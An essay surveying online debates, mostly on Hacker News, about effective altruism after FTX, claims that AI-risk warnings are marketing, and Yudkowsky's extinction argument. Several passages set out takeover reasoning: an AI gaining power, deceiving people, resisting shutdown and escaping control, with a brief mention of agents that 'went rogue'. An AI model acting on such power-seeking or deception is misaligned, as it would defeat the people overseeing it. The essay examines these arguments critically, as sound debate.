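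Two people who had left Alameda at that time disagreed about Vaughan's account. ftxthrowaway called it inaccurate, especially on the departures and the ownership dispute, and said there was "no elaborate conspiracy". nbouscal thought that part overstated but not fundamentally wrong. In the 2025 Hacker News thread, ChadNauseam asked how charities could have spotted a bad actor when the investors who gave him millions had not. That is a fair defence of most people who took his money, but a weaker one for any leaders who had heard from his former staff, since they had a warning that outside investors may have lacked.

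Other defenders objected to judging a movement by its worst member. metalcrow compared this to judging Judaism by Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history. RobinL said that notorious supporters are a biased sample, and that a typical supporter just gives away part of an ordinary income and tries to choose charities well. Joeboy complained that critics never seem to count the hundreds of thousands of lives such donations have saved. Joeboy added that museums and universities take drug dealers' money without harm to their reputations, yet people judge effective altruism's moral character by a fraudster's donations.

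These replies successfully defend malaria charities. Anyone can check the trials behind mosquito nets without trusting the person who pays for the nets. Donors to AI safety have much less to check, because no trial can measure how many catastrophes a research grant prevented, so they depend on the judgement and honesty of the people who choose the projects. Joeboy, though a defender, had been unhappy with how much of Bankman-Fried's money went to AI risk, and thought that favourable press had made the movement's leaders careless. notahacker made a similar distinction, writing that people do not mind the claim that some charities have better evidence than others, but do mind the further claim that donating "to charities like OpenAI" would be even more effective. Neither objection bears on whether AI is dangerous, because that does not depend on who pays for the research.

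On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX's bankruptcy, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Some Hacker News commenters blamed the movement, while others replied that the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Critics now complained that effective altruists had trusted a wealthy founder too little, almost the reverse of the complaint about FTX.

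The dispute also makes it hard to treat effective altruists and AI executives as one group. In the June exchange, tancop said the movement was split between a faction "around sam and dario", which wants to build a good superintelligence before anyone builds a bad one, and pessimists such as Yudkowsky who want to stop all development. "Sam and dario" are presumably Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But directors with links to the movement had voted to remove Altman, so he is an odd choice to lead one of its factions.

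### The charge that warnings about AI are marketing

notahacker's suspicion of people whose ideals happen to make them rich also extends to AI companies that warn of catastrophe. In April 2026 the BBC published "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", and within about an hour the Hacker News thread had roughly 170 points and 113 comments on frontpage. The commenters were arguing about companies, and effective altruism hardly came up.

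Commenters disagreed about what the companies gain from fear. tangotaylor thought it flatters customers, who want a tool powerful enough to end the world and like to think they are too good to misuse it. gdiamos once thought talk of killer robots in AI labs was a Hollywood idea, then saw how well it raised money. Critics quoted in the BBC article said talk of an apocalypse distracts people from the damage AI already does.

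Several commenters suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. FiberBundle argued that if the best models stop improving much, customers will not pay high prices for them when free models with downloadable weights are nearly as good. A company that has persuaded the government that AI is dangerous could then ask it to restrict the free models. FiberBundle thought Anthropic was especially hostile to them. On this theory, a company could benefit from safety rules that hurt it, as long as they hurt its competitors more.

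scratchyone thought that people should have seen through the warnings in 2019, when OpenAI called its early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. elar_verole replied that the company had mostly feared spam, deepfakes and manipulation, and that the present state of the internet had proved it right.

Commenters had a similar argument about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had declined to release widely because it was so good at finding security flaws. b00ty4breakfast called the announcement an obvious publicity stunt, since a company with a truly dangerous product would keep quiet while making it safe. SpicyLemonZest replied that Anthropic had explained that it could not keep quiet because there were too many flaws to fix without outside partners. b00ty4breakfast called that explanation a "crock". tptacek wrote that people in software security overwhelmingly expected the leading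 models to find a great many critical flaws, and disagreed only about whether Mythos was a big advance over rival models. If those expectations were right, the danger was real even if Anthropic also gained publicity by announcing it.

Proponents of the marketing theory also have to explain why other industries do not advertise this way. The BBC article itself observed that McDonald's does not announce a burger too delicious to grill for the public, and SpicyLemonZest complained that its author never returned to the puzzle. DennisP pointed out that oil companies do not brag about climate change, and that an AI company could impress people by promising to cure cancer, without alarming legislators. tangotaylor answered that McDonald's sells the burger, while an AI company is "essentially selling you the grill". People may well want a dangerous tool for the power it gives them. But in reply to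 a similar argument, DennisP said that the companies describe a future AI that could also take power away from its users, which is a poor way to sell it to them.

The warnings also predate the companies. staminade noted that philosophers, technologists and novelists had discussed the danger for decades, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. DalasNoin cited Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman said this before he helped found OpenAI later that year, so he was not advertising one of its products.

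Imnimo focused less on customers and more on hiring, arguing that many AI researchers will not work for a company that ignores catastrophic risk, so a chief executive has to take the subject seriously in public to recruit them. As an example, Imnimo cited OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, and doubted that Altman had ever intended to keep it. james2doyle put the real figure at 1% or 2%. Imnimo thought Amodei "a bit more of a true believer", and ben_w agreed that he seemed to care even when it hurt his company, citing Anthropic's refusal of a demand from the US government. But throwaway911282 called Amodei the biggest proponent of marketing by fear.

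Proof that fear helps sales would not show whether Amodei or anyone else believes what they say, because a warning can be both sincere and profitable, as roxolotl acknowledged. Micanthus doubted that Altman and his fellow executives expect superintelligence soon, because if they did, they would be risking their own lives by acting so recklessly. But Micanthus still worried about an AI catastrophe, and pointed out that plenty of intelligent people who don't work for AI companies and have nothing to sell are worried too.

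## What commenters say about the AI risk argument itself

Some Hacker News commenters try to keep discussion on whether AI is dangerous rather than on the character of the people who warn about it. In a March 2025 thread on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one user called Dan Hendrycks and his allies "deeply unserious people". Hendrycks had helped write an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed. Another user thought the comment read like a personal attack and asked for a substantive argument.

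### Yudkowsky's case and an early answer to it

Yudkowsky's case has four main steps. Companies will eventually build AI far more intelligent than people unless governments stop them. Nobody knows how to give such an AI the goals its builders intend, because they shape it through training and cannot write those goals in directly. An AI with almost any other goal would have reasons to gain power and resist being switched off. It would also be clever enough to succeed, and humanity would get no second attempt.

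Yudkowsky made this argument to a wide audience in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which *Time* published on 29 March 2023. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky conceded to Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the message might put some people off, but he thought somebody had to say it.

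Programmers had been arguing about such claims for years. In 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", in which he set out the premises of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and attacked them. To show how little intelligence can do by itself, he asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. He doubted that brilliant minds pursue goals single-mindedly, citing a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing video games. He also defended judging the idea by the people it attracts, comparing this to walking away from robed strangers without first refuting their beliefs.

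Commenters still raise the point about Hawking's cat. In November 2025 XorNot wrote that an AI in a data centre has "precious few actual useful effectors in reality", meaning ways to act on the physical world. But Hawking could have asked someone else to catch the cat, and an AI that can persuade or pay people could also get them to act for it.

### The *Time* article and the charge of violence

In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips such runs need and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not agreed to the halt. According to frontpage, the larger of two Hacker News threads about the article had 219 points and 404 comments. The smaller had 36 and 79. Both had more comments than points, so the site's 2013 ranking rules would have pushed them down the page.

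When a user resubmitted the article in 2025, it got six points and a few comments. vouaobrasil wanted to shut AI down forever, while sherdil2022 thought it was too late. constantcrying called Yudkowsky "the best hype man for AI". titanomachian thought he wasn't radical enough, asked what Sarah Connor would do, and offered to back a plan like the one in *Terminator 2*. In the film, Connor sets out to kill an AI engineer and then helps blow up his company's laboratory.

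The dispute over airstrikes also divided effective altruists. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the article objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter thought the movement should now take its own warnings against crude utilitarian reasoning seriously. A LessWrong comment, *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, quotes Yudkowsky denying that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first against a country that refused to sign. He said he meant that other countries should believe the threat of a conventional strike, even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation.

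In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a few data centres under international supervision. He admits that the treaty relies on force, but argues that lawful force is predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying the law. That is a good answer to the charge that he encourages vigilantes, but it works less well for a country that never signed, since it has broken no treaty and bombing it would be an act of war.

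The charge about vigilantes came up in April 2026, after someone attacked Altman with a Molotov cocktail. A thread called *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence* had 55 points and 71 comments within about an hour on the front page. ("Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.) PaulHoule wrote that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky would take direct action instead of posting on LessWrong. virissimo asked whether people who fear accidents in risky virus research must become terrorists.

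SpicyLemonZest pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken lawful direct action by meeting Senator Bernie Sanders, who then proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. jmull thought the attacker had only turned people against his own cause. According to hax0ron3, even killing every AI engineer would probably delay the technology by only a decade or so, because governments consider it vital to their security.

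handoflixue passed on an analogy from Yudkowsky's own rebuttal. However certain parents are that their child has terminal cancer, they have no reason to kill puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. This explains why a believer can reject violence, but only for as long as violence doesn't work. MostlyStable offered a firmer reason, that some acts are wrong even if they would prevent extinction. arduanika was unmoved by either answer, and objected that Yudkowsky doesn't get to decide alone what follows from his ideas.

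### The defenders' best case

In early November 2025, Hacker News users discussed Ben Goertzel's rebuttal of the book. Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities). The thread, *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong*, was on the front page with 89 points after ten hours. Goertzel accepted that a very intelligent mind could in theory have stupid values, but argued that in practice certain kinds of mind develop certain kinds of values, so the important work is to raise AI well. The commenter delichon replied that people can't consistently raise grateful human children.

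lukeschlather defended Goertzel's side with a more specific claim. Nobody would end up with a murderous AI by accident, because its makers would have to train it deliberately to lie, to hide things and to gather power unnoticed. An AI trained to be honest and kind is unlikely to turn out the opposite.

mitthrowaway2 answered that deception and power are useful for almost any goal that people might resist. A shepherd needs no inborn urge to build fences and kill wolves, because wanting to keep the sheep alive is reason enough. rafabulsing observed that nobody tells children to lie, yet they all discover it. A company can train an AI to be honest and kind, rafabulsing added, but philosophers have never agreed on what is true or good, and a small mistake could be catastrophic in a very powerful system.

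dminik gave an example from existing models. Their makers wanted truthful answers, but trained them to give answers that look correct at first glance, so the models make things up. This is good evidence that training can miss its target. It is weaker evidence that the error would be lethal, and czl suggested that methods of control might improve along with the AI.

hollerith contrasted AI companies with the scientists at Los Alamos, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion before setting it off. No AI company can do a similar calculation before a large training run, hollerith argued, so any run that includes major design changes might produce something far more capable than anyone expected. Yudkowsky made much the same point in *Time*, writing that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. Neither of them has to show that the next model will be dangerous, only that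 its makers can't rule it out.

### Long chains of likely steps

The former insider in the Zizians thread complained that rationalists treat a string of near-certainties as a certainty. In the August 2025 thread about Brennan's article, jl6 made the same complaint, writing that each step in such reasoning seems watertight but is "a little bit leaky". dan_quixote, a former mechanical engineer, compared this to an assembly in which every part is slightly off and the whole no longer fits. If a conclusion needs five steps, each 90% likely given that the earlier ones are true, it is 59% likely. With ten steps, it is 35% likely.

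toasterlovin called this the best argument against AI doom, which by that commenter's count has "8 or so independent prerequisites". Anyone whose p(doom), or estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, is 80% is therefore probably not thinking about the issue properly. Eight steps at 80% each do give only 17%, and each step would have to be about 97% likely for the total to reach 80%. That is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It is much less comforting to everyone else, since a 17% chance of extinction would still be appalling.

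The steps being multiplied are also not independent. An AI far more intelligent than people is more likely to be able to deceive them, and one that can deceive them is more likely to escape their control. Someone who estimates the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened will get an overall probability that is too low.

godelski objected that combining inferences can also raise a probability. Suppose one person in a thousand is a vampire, and a test detects 95% of vampires but also flags 1% of ordinary people. Someone who tests positive once has only an 8.7% chance of being a vampire. A second positive result raises this to about 90%, and a third to more than 99%.

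Dylan16807 replied that godelski had described three pieces of evidence for one claim, whereas the others meant a chain in which each claim depends on the one before. If three links each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chain has a 27% chance of failing, and adding a link can only weaken it. After many more comments, Dylan16807 suspected that they disagreed only about the meaning of "chain". Dylan16807 was right about what jl6 and the others had meant, but godelski's example matters for AI because several pieces of evidence can support a single link.

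For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that training will leave a powerful AI with harmful goals. They then learn of three findings, each three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. As p1necone said of the vampire tests, this works only if the errors are unrelated. If all three come from one flawed experiment, they count as one finding, and the probability should rise only to 25%.

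Yudkowsky's argument depends on several steps all being true, and some of them have their own evidence. Suppose there are four steps. One is that an AI would have harmful goals, and the other three are each 90% likely. If the probability of harmful goals rises from 10% to 75%, the probability of the whole argument rises from about 7% to 55%. Even certainty about harmful goals would raise it only to about 73%, because the other three steps must also hold.

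Safety can also depend on several things all going right. isleyaardvark illustrated this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a booster has six seals that each work 99% of the time, and any one failure destroys it, the booster is only 94% safe. By hollerith's account, each big training run adds another chance of disaster. If each of 50 runs had an independent 1% chance of producing an AI that nobody could control, the chance of at least one such AI would be about 40%. Nobody knows the real figure for a single run, but multiplying probabilities can make continued safety look as unlikely as any particular disaster.

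### Tiny chances of infinite harm

The former insider's other complaint was about tiny chances of infinite harm. Rationalists call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for someone's money and promises an enormous reward later. If only expected value counts, a big enough promise makes it rational to pay.

One commenter in the Zizians thread thought this was a basic mistake, because a bigger promise is also harder to believe. If the chance of receiving a reward of size R is 0.5 divided by R, the expected reward is always 0.5, and paying $1 for it is always a bad deal. This works if the probability falls as fast as the reward grows, but expected value theory doesn't guarantee that it will. NoGravitas thought rationalists couldn't avoid the problem, because they have to keep an idea if it is technically possible and the imagined numbers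 are big enough, while normal people drop it once it is clearly a fantasy.

Most people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities, as Pascal's mugging does. People in the industry give estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting infinite harms or hypothetical future people. Yudkowsky's argument is even less like Pascal's mugging, since he thinks going ahead would almost certainly lead to death.

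A critic can still question the 10% estimate. There is no record of past superintelligences to check it against, so it is a judgement, and people who spend their days among others who share it may be too confident. But anyone who makes this objection has to argue about the steps in the case, and calling the reasoning Pascal's mugging doesn't do that.

### A low p(doom) and a serious worry

godelski, who works on the architecture of AI models, is "confident P(doom) is quite low" but takes safety seriously. In another August 2025 comment, godelski explained that the probability hardly matters when the cost is so great, provided it isn't approximately zero. This brings godelski, a critic of the doomers, closer than Yudkowsky to the reasoning that the mugging objection attacks.

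godelski thinks doomers make safety work harder. Researchers need time to learn how models work, but people who believe that catastrophe is close say there is no time for details, and so do companies rushing out their next product. Talk of doom also suggests that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. The United States then can't stop for fear that China will get there first, China can't stop for the same reason, and people who rush make mistakes. godelski calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and thinks it helps executives like Altman, who can say that only they will build AI both safely and fast.

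godelski would have the rival countries develop AI together and in the open, so that nobody gets it first, and treat secret programmes as acts of aggression. godelski doubted that governments would agree to this but thought it more achievable than a halt. The proposal has more in common with Yudkowsky's treaty than its author's tone suggests, because both require inspection and some way to punish cheats.

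empiricus found most of this reasonable but replied that the doom argument is probably the only argument for cooperating and slowing the race. Which of them is right depends on what governments come to believe. If they expect AI to be a weapon that its owner can aim, they have a reason to race. Yudkowsky's claim is that nobody could aim it and the winner would die with everyone else, which would give them a reason to stop. A government that hears only that AI is immensely powerful may well draw godelski's conclusion.

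### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he had heard executives express more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many others had not. A Hacker News thread about the resignation had 564 points and 766 comments after nine hours.

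The charge that such warnings are marketing doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. In another Hacker News thread that month, a commenter still wondered whether the story was a publicity stunt and compared AI researchers to the boy who cried wolf.

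Others discussed Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic. One wrote that the public would be furious at someone who said such things while running a biology lab, and that Hubinger showed he didn't really believe it by not quitting. Another replied that if the chance of destruction is 10% with him at Anthropic and would be 13% without him, he ought to stay. The logic is sound, but it assumes that one researcher makes a very large difference. A third suggested that he might just be very well paid. The criticism of Hubinger for staying doesn't apply to Coxon, who quit.

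Three Anthropic researchers spoke out that night, but their statements aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because they worked at the same company and presumably saw many of the same results. The statements are strong evidence that fear inside the company is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is justified.

Progress in AI has made the sceptics' replies harder to defend. In November 2025 sublinear described the technology as a fancy "magic 8-ball" that "isn't impressing anyone". WhyOhWhyQ, who claimed to be among the site's biggest AI haters, already considered the programming agent Claude Code an AGI. In April 2026 drivebyhooting asked whether language models could build a chip foundry, make nuclear weapons or manufacture drones. These are different people, but a sceptic who has to pick tasks as hard as building a chip foundry has conceded a good deal about what AI can already do.

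In the September 2026 thread, one commenter argued that a language model only generates text, and that people choose to connect it to systems that act. Another compared this to arguing over which piece of metal in a gun is legally the firearm. Companies were already giving models tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which agents went rogue. A usually optimistic commenter ranked them among the most significant incidents of the past century, and complained that the companies just fixed each flaw and moved on.

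toasterlovin had said in 2025 that worry would be justified if some of the prerequisites came true within ten years. Each one that does drops out of the multiplication. If two of eight steps at 80% have already happened, the total rises from 17% to 26%. Software that acts by itself was one thing that sceptics used to doubt, though an agent that misbehaves is still a long way from one that could defeat humanity.

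Several commenters wanted that gap filled. One asked for a "plausible series of clearly linked steps" instead of science fiction. The request is reasonable but difficult for defenders, because each detail they add makes that exact scenario less likely, and a critic can then multiply the probabilities of the steps. There may also be many other routes to the same outcome. lawlessone had described one in September 2025, in which AI never attacks anyone but outcompetes people in business and politics until they become an underclass.

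The September commenters also returned to the idea of a treaty. Some thought restraining American companies would achieve nothing if Chinese companies carried on. One of them thought a halt would need a global agreement, perhaps with a nuclear attack as the penalty for breaking it, a threat Yudkowsky had denied making in 2023.
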